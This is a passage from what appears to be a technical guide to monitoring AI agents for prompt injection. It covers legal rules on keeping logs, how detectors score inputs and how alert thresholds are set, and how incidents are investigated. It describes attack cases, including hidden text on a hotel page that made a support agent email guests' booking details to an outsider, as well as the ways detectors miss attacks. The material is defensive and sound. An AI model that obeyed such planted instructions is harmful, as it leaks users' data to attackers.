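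Barczentewicz notes that members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments and expects the talks to continue into 2027. Lewis Silkin reports that EU leaders want to finish by the end of 2027. Operators should plan around the existing rules for now.

### The AI Act's rules on logs

While the GDPR pushes operators to keep less, the AI Act sets a minimum retention period for some logs. This minimum applies only to high-risk systems, which include AI used in recruitment or lending and safety components of certain products. It would cover a recruiter's CV-screening tool that reads hidden instructions in an application, but not most customer-support assistants.

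Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the European Commission's *Article 12* lists specific items to record only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

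Both minimums apply unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. None of the three articles explicitly requires keeping full prompts, so an operator could probably comply by keeping a record of events for six months and deleting the text much sooner. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check or decide something. Recording how people supervise an AI system could help explain such failures, but it would also mean monitoring staff more closely.

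The log rules do not apply yet. The Council gave final approval to an amendment, the AI Omnibus, on 29 June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The official text on EUR-Lex does not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 but delays their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

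### GPT@EC and Anthropic compared

The EDPS uses GPT@EC for its own work, and its privacy notice for staff describes prompt monitoring in unusual detail. Staff choose a model that runs either on the Commission's own servers or in a commercial cloud. In either case, a scanner on the Commission's servers checks the prompt and the answer for abusive content and suspicious activity. According to the EDPS, the scanner works on the fly and the system stores nothing for this purpose. The notice does not mention prompt injection, so it is unclear how well the scanner would detect instructions hidden in a document.

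The cloud provider's own abuse monitoring, which could scan users' text, is switched off for GPT@EC, so the scanner covers the cloud models too. The cloud companies do not store prompts or answers, and their contracts bar them from looking at either.

The text remains after the scan because a separate audit log records every exchange, including the user's email address and IP address, the full prompt and answer, and the scanner's result. The Commission keeps its security and audit logs for one year. It encrypts the chat details, and the EDPS states that nobody can read them, not even administrators. If that were literally true, the details would be useless for an audit. The European Ombudsman mentions procedures for managing the encryption keys and logging access to them, so most likely staff can't read the chats in daily work but someone can obtain a key for an investigation. Users can delete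 their chat history at any time, but the notice doesn't indicate that this also removes the audit copy.

The two institutions also describe the retention period differently. The European Ombudsman refers readers to the Commission's record for retention periods but also mentions "90-day retention of users' interactions". That document covers a pilot and dates from late 2025, so the period may have changed, or the 90 days may apply to a different copy of the text. Neither document explains the difference. The Ombudsman calls the Commission a processor, while the EDPS treats it as a processor for running the service and a separate controller for purposes it sets itself, such as security monitoring.

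Anthropic requires data retention for its most capable models. Some of its business customers have zero data retention, a contract setting under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, customers have had to give this up since 9 June 2026 to use Mythos-class models, and Anthropic can add future models of similar capability. The company or its cloud partner keeps prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days. By default, no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can get access, for example after an automated system flags something, and every access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets out different retention periods for consumer accounts.

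| Service and data | Retention period |
|---|---|
| GPT@EC, data used by the scanner | None for this purpose |
| GPT@EC, audit log including encrypted chats | 1 year according to the EDPS; the Ombudsman gives 90 days for user interactions |
| Anthropic, business use of its most capable models by former zero-retention customers | 30 days, longer if flagged or if the law requires it |
| Anthropic, consumer chats flagged as breaking its rules | Up to 2 years |
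| Anthropic, safety scores of those flagged chats | Up to 7 years |

Anthropic defends keeping prompts for 30 days by arguing that some attacks only become visible across many requests. A model provider is also better placed than any single customer to notice one attacker targeting many companies. The Commission's scanner can't do this because it checks only GPT@EC's traffic.

The main argument against the policy is that stored text can leak or end up in court, and some customers chose zero retention because they handle medical or legal secrets. Anthropic's explanation gives no figures for how many attacks it would miss without the stored text, so outsiders can't judge whether 30 days is the right period. Automatic deletion and tightly controlled access make the policy easier to defend. Retention is also set separately for each workspace, so customers can send confidential work to another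 model from a workspace that still has zero retention. An operator that has promised its own customers zero retention should check the retention policy before it switches models.

The seven-year period for scores is harder to justify. If Anthropic deletes a flagged chat after two years, it may keep the score for another five with nothing to check it against. A user who thinks the detector was wrong could no longer point to what she wrote, and Anthropic couldn't score the chat again with a better detector. A score reveals much less than a conversation, and a long record may help Anthropic recognise an attacker who returns, but an old score on its own is poor evidence for taking action against anyone.

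### Interception law in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so people who object to having their chats recorded often sue under wiretapping laws. The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intentionally intercepting the contents of a communication while it is in transit. It exempts parties to the conversation, unless they record it in order to commit a crime or another wrongful act. An operator is normally a party to conversations with its own chatbot, so federal law usually allows it to log them.

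The act also has a provider exception, which lets companies that provide a communications service intercept messages in the normal course of business if this is necessary to run the service or to protect their rights or property. An email company that scans messages for injections has a good claim to this exception, but a company that only offers a chatbot may not count as providing a communications service. In older telephone fraud cases, courts looked for a substantial connection between the monitoring and the threat, so the exception is unlikely to excuse unlimited monitoring.

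State law can be stricter. The California Invasion of Privacy Act generally requires the consent of everyone in a conversation and allows damages of $5,000 per violation, which makes it attractive for class actions. Many recent suits concern an outside company that supplies the chatbot or analyses the conversation. Some courts treat such a vendor as the operator's tool, much like a tape recorder, while others treat it as a third party listening in if it is able to use the conversation for its own purposes.

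In Ambriz v. Google (February 2025), people who had phoned companies such as Verizon complained that Google had used AI to listen to their calls and assist the companies' agents. A federal court in California let the case go ahead because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls to improve its models, whether or not it did. In August 2025, another judge in the same district allowed similar claims to proceed against ConverseNow, whose AI assistant takes phone orders for restaurants. The plaintiff, a restaurant customer, said the company used callers' data to improve its products. Neither ruling decided whether the company had broken the law.

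Plaintiffs need evidence at later stages of a lawsuit. In Gutierrez v. Converse (July 2025), a federal appeals court ruled for the shoe company, whose website chat ran on Salesforce software, because the plaintiff had no evidence that Salesforce read messages in transit.

These cases matter to any operator that sends users' messages to an outside detector, because a vendor that may train its detector on those messages looks a lot like the defendants in Ambriz and ConverseNow. The operator can reduce the risk by forbidding such reuse in the contract, or by running the detector itself, as the Commission does. It should also tell users about the recording and the vendor before they type their first message, since a later notice is weak evidence of consent. An agent that opens an email already in an inbox is probably not intercepting it in transit, though other privacy laws may still apply.

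### Monitoring staff

Employers can usually monitor work systems, but in Europe banning private use is not enough to justify reading employees' messages. In Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017), a company that had banned personal use of its computers read an engineer's private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour because the Romanian courts had not properly examined whether he knew the extent of the monitoring in advance or whether the company could have used a less intrusive method.

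Workplace rules may also apply to a prompt log. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, has a say over technology that can monitor their behaviour. Article 26 of the AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. US employers have more freedom, particularly if staff have accepted a monitoring policy, but New York requires employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring.

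Security logs can easily end up being used to discipline staff. The EDPS tells its staff that it may request information from the Commission for security incidents, administrative enquiries and disciplinary proceedings. Stating this openly is fair, but an employer should set a high bar for using logs in disciplinary cases, because in an indirect injection the log may show an employee's account sending a contract to a stranger when she had only asked for a summary. If staff fear that managers will read their prompts, some may switch to personal accounts on other services, where the employer can't detect attacks.

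### When a court orders an operator to keep logs

A court can order a company to keep data beyond its normal retention period. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would normally delete, including conversations that users had deleted. The order came in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, who wanted to look for cases in which ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

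OpenAI said the order did not affect its Enterprise and Edu customers, or developers with zero data retention. The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, though OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. In November the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge affirmed this on 5 January 2026. Removing names and addresses gives users some protection, but a detailed enough account of someone's life can still identify them.

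Regulators may gain similar powers. The amended AI Act on EUR-Lex allows the EU's AI Office to require the companies it supervises to keep any data the office considers necessary to check their compliance.

A US court order can also conflict with the GDPR, which accepts a "legal obligation" as grounds for processing personal data only if EU or member-state law imposes it. An operator with European users would need another legal basis, probably its legitimate interest in defending the case, and could keep only the data that basis justifies.

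Operators' privacy notices should explain that a court may extend the normal retention period. Their systems should be able to suspend deletion for particular accounts or dates, because an operator that can only suspend it for everyone may have to keep far more than the court needs. If an operator encrypts each day's text with a single key for all users and destroys that key on schedule, saving one person's conversation means saving everyone's from that day, unless the operator copies the conversation to a separate store before destroying the key.

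## Scoring inputs and choosing when to raise an alert

In the log entry above, a detector gave the malicious email an injection score of 0.61, and the system let it through because the threshold was 0.80. A threshold of 0.60 would have caught it but would also have flagged more harmless email. The increase depends on the kind of detector and the text it screens. Because attacks are rare, flagging even a small share of harmless emails can produce more false alarms than real ones.

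### How detectors produce a score

The simplest detectors use pattern rules, which search for wording typical of attacks. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, published a full set of rules with their weights. An attempt to cancel earlier instructions adds 3.6 points to a text's score, and signs of evasion, such as asking for the answer in code, add 2.8. If both occur, the text gets another 2.0, for a total of 8.4. The rules subtract 1.2 points from some texts that look like teaching or research material, if they show no sign of override, evasion or harm.

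Rules take almost no compute to run, and an analyst can see which ones matched, but attackers can evade them by using other words. Shire and Kim tested a keyword detector on PIDS-Bench, their collection of test prompts. In the main test, it caught only 3.5% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. But it flagged 22.9% of a separate set of harmless prompts about security, because people who discuss attacks use the same words as attackers.

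Fine-tuned classifiers are small language models that developers train further on examples labelled as attacks or harmless text. The classifier computes a single number for each text, called a logit, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's Prompt Guard 2 models took about 45 milliseconds per input. Classifiers tend to do badly on text unlike their training examples. Many read only 512 tokens at a time, so the software must either cut a longer document short or score it in pieces and take the highest score. Scoring in pieces gives a long harmless document more chances to cause a false alarm.

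An operator can also use a general-purpose language model as a judge. The judge can output a probability, or the software can compare how likely the model is to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". A judge can use the user's request to distinguish a payment the user asked for from one she didn't. But it is slow, averaging 3.9 seconds per input in tests by Lan and colleagues.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen models at judging whether web pages contained injections, using mostly injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered. The leading judges cost between $19 and $181 per 1,000 pages, while a small detector trained for the job cost $0.18. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate judge, flagged about 14–15% of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4–5% but missed more attacks. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge at least a quarter of the pages, so an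 operator would also need a rule for refusals.

Models sometimes follow an injection they can recognise. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged that page when asked only to classify it. A separate check can therefore help even if it uses the same model as the agent.

Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal state instead of the text. The software takes the numbers in one layer of the model just before it replies, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up. This takes little extra computation because the model produces those numbers anyway, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model rarely have. *BASIS* (2026), which uses probes on the model's attention, reports almost perfect detection on every model and task tested. Other tests of probes, described below, suggest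 treating such results with caution.

The last kind of detector scores a whole sequence of actions. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) converts each step of an agent's run (the tool, the stated reasoning, the arguments and the result) into a list of numbers and adds details such as whether the recipient is in the user's contacts. A small model then processes the steps in order, predicts whether an attacker hijacked the run, and labels each step as harmless, as the point where the injection entered, as hijacked, or as an injection the agent resisted.

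DriftNet has under two million trainable parameters and needs only the log. On its test data, it flagged none of the 218 attacks the agent had resisted and 2.9% of the harmless runs that looked suspicious. But all the runs are synthetic and come from a single generator, and a simple lookup of names in the data can identify hijacked runs with 86% accuracy. Real logs will probably be less tidy. Such a detector can also detect an action only after it is logged, which may be too late to stop a payment.

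### Why most alerts are false

Recall is the share of real attacks that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. An analyst looking at an alert wants to know something else, which is how likely the alert is to be real. Precision, the share of flagged items that are really attacks, answers that question, and it also depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is really an attack:

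precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a system receives one million inputs, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its detector has 98% recall and a 1.3% false-positive rate. The detector flags 980 attacks and about 12,990 of the 999,000 harmless inputs. Precision is therefore 980 ÷ 13,970, or 7%, and an analyst would see about 13 false alarms for every real attack.

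Better recall would hardly help, since catching all 1,000 attacks would raise precision to only 7.1%. Lowering the false-positive rate would help much more, but with recall unchanged, it would have to fall below 0.1% for half the alerts to be real.

PIDS-Bench also shows precision falling as attacks become rarer. Shire and Kim calculated the precision of their best detector, a fine-tuned classifier, for different mixes of traffic, keeping the detector and its threshold the same. Precision was 0.893 with 9 harmless inputs per attack, 0.431 with 99 and 0.070 with 999. For another classifier, it fell from 0.813 to 0.038. Attacks may be even rarer in practice. At eight injected pages per million, roughly what Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, the detector in the worked case would raise over 1,600 false alarms for each real attack.

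This problem is hard to see in test sets because researchers fill them with attacks. Attacks make up 53% of the main PIDS-Bench test and 88% of the test used by Lan and colleagues, so a program that flagged everything in the latter would have a precision of 88%. The collection process for *BrowseSafe++* is more realistic. A classifier and a list of keyword patterns picked out almost 1.1 million different pages that a deployed browser agent had read. Three language models then voted on each page, and only 5.3% of the pages got the four votes out of six needed to count as an injection. That figure is only a rough measure of precision, because the patterns were loose and the voting rule fairly strict, but it is close to the 7% in the worked case.

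A detector's precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic it sees. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, doesn't depend on the base rate. When 2% of runs contained attacks, the detector's precision was only 7.6% at a threshold meant to catch 80% of them. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs, 39% of harmless runs that resembled attacks and 22% of runs in which an attack had failed. A precision figure therefore means little without a description of the harmless items. Operators also need to decide whether an alert on a failed attack counts as a false alarm. It does if they are looking for compromises, but not if they want to know about every attempt.

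*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on the related problem of detecting deception, recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates, since operators rarely know the true one. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 attacks in the worked case target payments, and the agent makes 10,000 payment calls in total. If the detector has the same error rates on those calls, its precision there is about 76%. Checking only payments would miss the other 600 attacks, so it makes sense only if those attacks would do much less damage.

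### Adding a second check

Operators can also send flagged items to a slower, more accurate check. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the real attacks and 1% of the false alarms in the worked case. That leaves 882 attacks and about 130 false alarms, so precision rises from 7% to about 87%. Recall falls from 98% to 88% because the check wrongly dismisses 98 attacks. At 3.9 seconds each, checking the 13,970 flagged items takes about 15 hours of model time, compared with 45 days for the full million.

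The real gain will usually be smaller, because two detectors often make the same mistakes. A judge that flags 1% of ordinary messages may flag far more of those that a classifier has already wrongly flagged, since both may react to the same words. If the judge keeps 30% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 3,900 remain and precision is only 18%. The judge also can't catch attacks that the classifier missed, because it checks only the messages the classifier flagged.

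PIDS-Bench suggests that detectors often make the same mistakes. The keyword detector and three trained detectors of different designs each flagged between 23% and 47% of the same set of harmless security prompts, though not necessarily the same prompts. To measure how much two checks' false alarms overlap, an operator can run both on a sample of its own traffic and count how many of the first check's false alarms the second also flags. The overlap will probably be smaller if the second check uses different evidence. In the worked log entry, for example, the second check could test whether the user had requested an email to that address, which doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the message.

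A badly tuned reviewer can also undo the benefit. Lan and colleagues tested three fast detectors, each of which sent its uncertain cases to GPT-5.5 for review. For the combined system to miss no more than 1% of attacks, each detector had to send more than 91% of inputs to the reviewer, and the system still blocked 41–46% of harmless inputs. They had set the reviewer's threshold at about 0.05 to avoid missing attacks, and that threshold flagged 98.6% of the harmless examples in the data they used to choose it.

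### How detectors perform outside their own tests

Several studies in 2026 tested existing detectors on new data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors and two judges on the results that tools return to agents. Some of these results came from AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulate settings such as a bank or an online shop and include the correct tool calls for each task. Liu replayed those calls without a language model to produce results that were certain to be harmless, then planted attacks in the data, replayed the calls and labelled every result that had changed as injected. A third test set, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and answers about code.

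For each detector, Liu set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless items in the test, then measured recall. This favours the detectors, because an operator has to choose a threshold before seeing the traffic. The first column of figures below uses each detector's default threshold instead.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged at default threshold | Recall on AgentDojo | Recall on τ-bench | Recall on BIPIA |
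|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger model) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard is the best detector on BIPIA but nearly useless on AgentDojo. Its training data explains the difference, as it includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also includes 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of text inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52% of the tool results containing those 53 attacks and 56% of those containing the other nine, so having seen the wording didn't help. Horizon-Labs led both agent tests, although Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the three test sets. Its developers had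 trained it on text that resembles what agents read.

At default thresholds, detectors' false-positive rates ranged from zero to over 90%. PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password change. False alarms also add up over a task. AgentDojo tasks averaged about 3.5 tool results, so ProtectAI v2, which flagged 30% of results, would have interrupted 69% of tasks. Detectors with many false alarms on one agent test usually had many on the other, while recall was much less consistent. Operators should therefore measure false alarms on their own traffic first, which requires no attack examples.

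Labelling each text with its source can help with scoring as well as investigations. The detector Sheltron accepts such labels, and labelling texts as tool results cut its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 86% to 4%.

Default thresholds can also miss nearly all attacks. Lan and colleagues tested 47,611 examples, and at the default threshold of 0.5 the two Prompt Guard 2 models missed 93% and 91% of attacks. At a 1% false-positive rate, no method caught more than 12.5%. These results may differ from Liu's for Prompt Guard 2 because 86% of the attacks came from BIPIA, where Liu also found Prompt Guard 2 weak.

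A threshold chosen for one kind of text may fail on another. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless inputs from a direct-injection test, then applied them to indirect injections, where the detectors missed 69–97% of attacks. Resetting the threshold using harmless documents from the indirect-injection setting didn't help one detector, ProtectAI v2. It scored those documents so high that keeping false alarms at 1% required the maximum threshold, at which it missed over 98% of attacks.

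More advanced detectors don't always perform better, either. Akinrele and Gowda trained several on the same 694 prompts and tested them on other data. One test mixed harmful requests with ordinary instructions, so it covered more than prompt injection. The table shows recall on that test for a detector that only weighs which words occur, one that uses embeddings, and a fine-tuned classifier.

| Detector | Recall at 1% false positives | At 5% | At 10% |
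|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights | 11% | 28% | 40% |
| Embeddings | 19% | 41% | 53% |
| Fine-tuned classifier (RoBERTa) | 44% | 58% | 63% |

In another test, the harmless prompts contained words typical of attacks. The word-weight detector had the best balance between false positives and missed attacks at its chosen threshold. LLM Guard, an open-source scanner that uses ProtectAI v2, caught no attacks in this test at a 1% false-positive rate and 0.3% of them at a 5% rate. On a more conventional set of injections, LLM Guard caught more attacks at both rates than any other detector in the comparison.

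Many classifiers still struggle most with text about security. When Shire and Kim ran their best detector on harmless security prompts, 32% scored above 0.9 and 63% scored below 0.1, so moving the threshold between those values makes little difference. No threshold on any of their three trained detectors flagged fewer than 10% of the harmless prompts drawn from public collections while keeping an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of at least 0.95. Such detectors could easily flag a developer's request for help with a system prompt that resists attacks.

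Extra training reduced false positives only on prompts that resembled the new examples. The researchers added 419 harmless prompts, written to look suspicious, to the training data. The best detector's false-positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on similar prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. Prompts collected from the operator's own users might work better, though the study didn't test this.

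Probes can score very well on the usual test without detecting injections. The harmless examples in that test come from other moments in the same attacked runs. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, noticed that these examples also differ from the attacks in their position in the conversation and in the length of the text. A simple classifier given only seven numbers describing position and length, without the text or the model's internal state, reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98 on the applications it was trained on.

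They then tested probes on six open models, using two fairer comparisons for each attack: the same moment in a run without the injection, and a harmless notice formatted like the attack. At the default threshold, the standard probe flagged a median of 80% of the clean moments and 98% of the harmless notices. After they added such examples to the training data and switched to another simple classifier, these figures fell to 17% and 11%.

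If 1% of tool results carry an attack, the standard probe sends 315,000 of every million to a second check, which takes 88 hours at one second each. The retrained probe sends 74,000, which takes 21 hours. In applications outside the training data, the retrained probe also raised fewer false alarms, but how many attacks it caught depended on the model and the threshold. With a threshold set on the new application's own traffic, it caught 74% of successful attacks, while the standard probe caught 87% with a similar amount of checking. Better training data is therefore most clearly worthwhile when the operator can collect it from the application being protected.

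All these studies used attacks written in advance, and attackers who adapt to a detector often defeat it.

### When a score is a probability

A score is calibrated if it works as a probability, so that about nine in ten items scoring 0.9 are attacks. A detector's scores may be calibrated on its test data and still be far too high in use, because attacks are rarer in real traffic than in the test data.

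Suppose that 90% of the items scored 0.9 are attacks in a test set where half of all items are attacks. The odds that such an item is an attack are then 9 to 1. If only one item in 1,000 is an attack in real traffic, the operator has to divide these odds by 999, which gives 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. An item would need a score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being an attack. This correction assumes that the attacks and the harmless items are of the same kinds as in the test, which the studies above give good reason to doubt.

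Detectors also tend to be overconfident. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number, chosen on a separate set of labelled examples. A number above 1 makes the scores less extreme. Lan and colleagues found that the attacks missed by the larger Prompt Guard 2 model had an average score of 0.01. Scaling raised this average to 0.29, which better reflected the model's uncertainty, but the model still missed the same 39,119 attacks at a threshold of 0.5. Scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't help a detector that ranks an attack below harmless text. Shire and Kim likewise found that scaling halved calibration error without changing which harmless prompts their detectors flagged.

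### Separate thresholds for logging, review and blocking

Calibrated scores let an operator choose thresholds by comparing the expected loss from each action. Lan and colleagues illustrate this with losses of 1 for blocking a harmless input, 100 for missing an attack and 0.5 for a review. If p is the probability that an item is an attack, the expected loss is 100 × p for allowing it and 1 − p for blocking it. Assuming the reviewer is always right, the loss for a review is 0.5 whatever p is. The final column below gives the matching scores for a detector calibrated on a test set of half attacks and half harmless inputs, when one in 1,000 items in deployment is an attack.

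| Probability of an attack | Cheapest action | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Allow | Below about 0.83 |
| 0.5% to 50% | Review | About 0.83 to 0.999 |
| Above 50% | Block | Above 0.999 |

An operator that blocked everything scoring above 0.5 here would mostly block harmless inputs. Thresholds should also depend on what the agent can do. A missed attack does much less harm when the agent can only summarise pages than when it can make payments, so an agent that can make payments needs lower thresholds.

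The threshold for logging can be lower still, because users don't notice when the system marks an item for longer storage. A logging threshold of 0.50 would have preserved the text of the email that scored 0.61 without blocking it, though the system would also keep more harmless conversations for longer.

Reviewers' time also limits how low the review threshold can be. If three analysts can each review 60 items a day, the threshold has to be high enough to flag at most about 180 items a day, even if the cost calculation gives a lower one. Otherwise a backlog builds up, and a real attack may wait in it for days.

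Many operators will lack well-calibrated scores. They can instead set a threshold from their own traffic by scoring a sample of recent harmless items and choosing the score that only 1% of them exceed. Using separate samples for user messages, emails and tool results gives each type its own threshold.

Estimating a very low false-positive rate takes a large sample. Only ten items in a sample of 10,000 lie above a threshold set at 0.1%, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. The sample may also contain attacks that nobody has noticed. If one item in 1,000 is an attack, the sample will contain about ten, and a good detector will give them the highest scores. The threshold would then be too high to catch them. Someone should therefore read the highest-scoring items and remove any attacks before setting the threshold.

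A threshold also applies only to one version of one detector. Shire and Kim trained the same classifier five times, changing only the random starting point, and the best threshold varied from 0.01 to 0.904. Operators should set thresholds again after every update.

### Alerts on rates

An operator can also raise an alert when the number of flags is unusual, even if no single flag looks serious. This makes use of low-scoring items that nobody has time to read. Some events, such as contact with a decoy (covered in a later section), deserve an alert even if they happen only once.

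A detector with a 1.3% false-positive rate that checks 10,000 harmless inputs an hour will produce about 130 flags an hour. If the flags are independent and arrive at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, so the standard deviation is the square root of the mean, or 11.4. An alert set four standard deviations above the mean would go off at 130 + 4 × 11.4, or about 176 flags in an hour, and chance alone would trigger it less than once a year.

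Real traffic is burstier because flags tend to come in groups. A user whose message gets blocked may resend it several times. One newsletter with an odd layout can reach hundreds of inboxes in a few minutes. A company may run its agents on a large batch of documents every Monday morning. Suppose the 130 flags come from 26 separate events that cause five flags each. The average is the same, but the standard deviation rises to 25.5. The alert at 176 would then go off by chance about six times a week, and a limit four standard deviations above the average would be 232.

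Past counts are therefore a better basis for the limit than the Poisson formula. The operator can compare each hour with the same hour in previous weeks and set the limit at a level that past counts rarely exceeded. Counting distinct texts instead of flags removes much of the effect of repeated messages. Separate counts for each source of text also help, because twenty flags from one website may stand out in that website's count but not in the total. Counts per account can reveal someone who keeps trying, and a later section discusses what to do about them.

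Rate alerts work poorly against patient attackers, because three extra attempts an hour are too few to notice when the normal count is 130. A sudden fall in the count should also raise an alert. If a detector that normally flags 130 items an hour flags none, it has probably stopped running, or an update has changed its scores.

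## Investigating alerts and finding patterns across requests

When an alert goes off, an analyst has to find out whether there was an attack, whether it worked and who else it reached. The damage doesn't always make this clear. If an employee's agent emails a contract to a stranger, the mail server's records look much as they would if someone had stolen the employee's password. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre notes that incidents involving language models can resemble malware, a hijacked account or an ordinary data breach, although the trigger and the evidence may differ.

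### Triage, from alert to test case

| Step | Decision | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm | Did the model read text that tries to redirect it? | Stored text |
| 2. Find the source | Who supplied that text? | Source labels, edit history |
| 3. Check for action | Is this an attempt or a compromise? | Tool calls and their final effects |
| 4. List the reach | Which data and tools did the attacker get to? | Tool arguments and results, the agent's permissions |
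| 5. Contain | What should be switched off, and what can keep running? | The list from step 4 |
| 6. Search | Which other sessions did the attack reach? | Hashes, document identifiers, destinations |
| 7. Notify | Who has to know, and by when? | The list of affected people and data |
| 8. Test | Would the same attack still work? | A safe copy of the attack |

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a booking site for small hotels. Its support agent reads guests' messages, looks up their bookings, opens description pages that the hotels write, and can send email. One Tuesday morning, the company switches on a check, a few lines of ordinary code that raise an alert if the agent emails an address that appears in neither the guest's message nor the booking. The first alert comes at 10:20, from a session in which a guest had asked whether her hotel had parking.

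The analyst first checks whether there was an injection, since the model might have made a mistake. She searches for the address in everything the model had read and finds it on the hotel's description page, in text that human visitors can't see. The text contains an instruction for AI assistants to send the guest's booking details to that address, so she treats it as an injection. If she had found nothing, she would have recorded a model error and passed the case to the developers.

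The page's history shows that the hotel's account added the text eight days earlier, but from a network the hotel had never used before. Either the hotel wrote the injection or someone stole its password. The guest is a victim in both cases. The analyst blocks the hotel's account from editing and leaves the guest's account alone.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), guidance from an industry group, also bases the response on where the injected text came from. Its prompt-injection playbook calls for suspending the session if the user sent the text, re-scoring or filtering the document if the agent retrieved it, and taking the agent offline if the text was in the agent's own configuration. The next steps are to alert the security team and log the incident. The playbook has no step for checking whether the model acted on the text or who else received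 it, though the framework's general advice covers both.

In the hotel case, the analyst can easily check whether the model acted. The agent called its email tool three seconds after it opened the page, the message contained the guest's booking, and the mail server confirmed delivery, so the analyst records a compromise.

Microsoft (2026) describes a harder case. A finance analyst clicks a link to a trusted news site and asks an AI tool to summarise the article. An attacker has added an instruction to the end of the link, and the tool passes the whole link to the model. The summary comes out slanted, and there is no tool call to find. An investigator would have to compare the summary with the article, or run the request several times with and without the extra text. The website's logs don't contain the instruction, because browsers never send that part of a link to the website. The analyst's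 employer may not have a copy of the prompt either, because it had not approved the tool.

Next, the hotel company's analyst lists what the attacker reached. The email gave the guest's name, phone number, hotel and arrival date, enough to write a convincing fake payment request. The agent could also have opened her past bookings or cancelled the current one, but the log contains no such calls. The Coalition for Secure AI advises investigators to check the records of connected components too, so the analyst looks at the booking database's query log and finds no sign of either action there. She rates the case as serious because of the risk of fraud.

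Containment can destroy evidence, so the framework advises making copies first. Deleting the page, for example, would remove the attack text. The analyst saves the page, the log entries and the agent's configuration, then blocks the page and the outside address. Shutting the agent down would leave hundreds of guests without help, so she keeps it running but stops it from emailing addresses outside the booking. If an agent keeps memory between sessions, the framework recommends resetting that memory, since an instruction saved there could continue to affect the agent after the page is gone.

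The page had been live for eight days, so the analyst searches the log for the page's hash. 64 sessions read it, and the agent sent the email in 11 of them. She then searches all outgoing email for the attacker's domain and finds three more cases, caused by another hotel's page with different wording. She blocks that page as well. The total is now 14 affected guests, and all the evidence still exists because the company keeps full text for two weeks.

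The company warns the guests about fake payment requests, contacts both hotels and reports the breach to its data protection regulator.

Finally, the company turns the case into a test. It copies the page into a closed system with invented guests and a harmless address, and runs the test whenever the model, the system prompt or a detector changes. One run isn't enough, because a model can respond differently to the same input. The agent followed the original injection in 11 of 64 sessions (17%), so without any fix, a single run would still pass 83% of the time, while twenty runs would all pass only about 2% of the time. The company should also test the email rule separately, by making the agent attempt the forbidden email and checking that the rule stops it.

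### When a compromise becomes a notifiable breach

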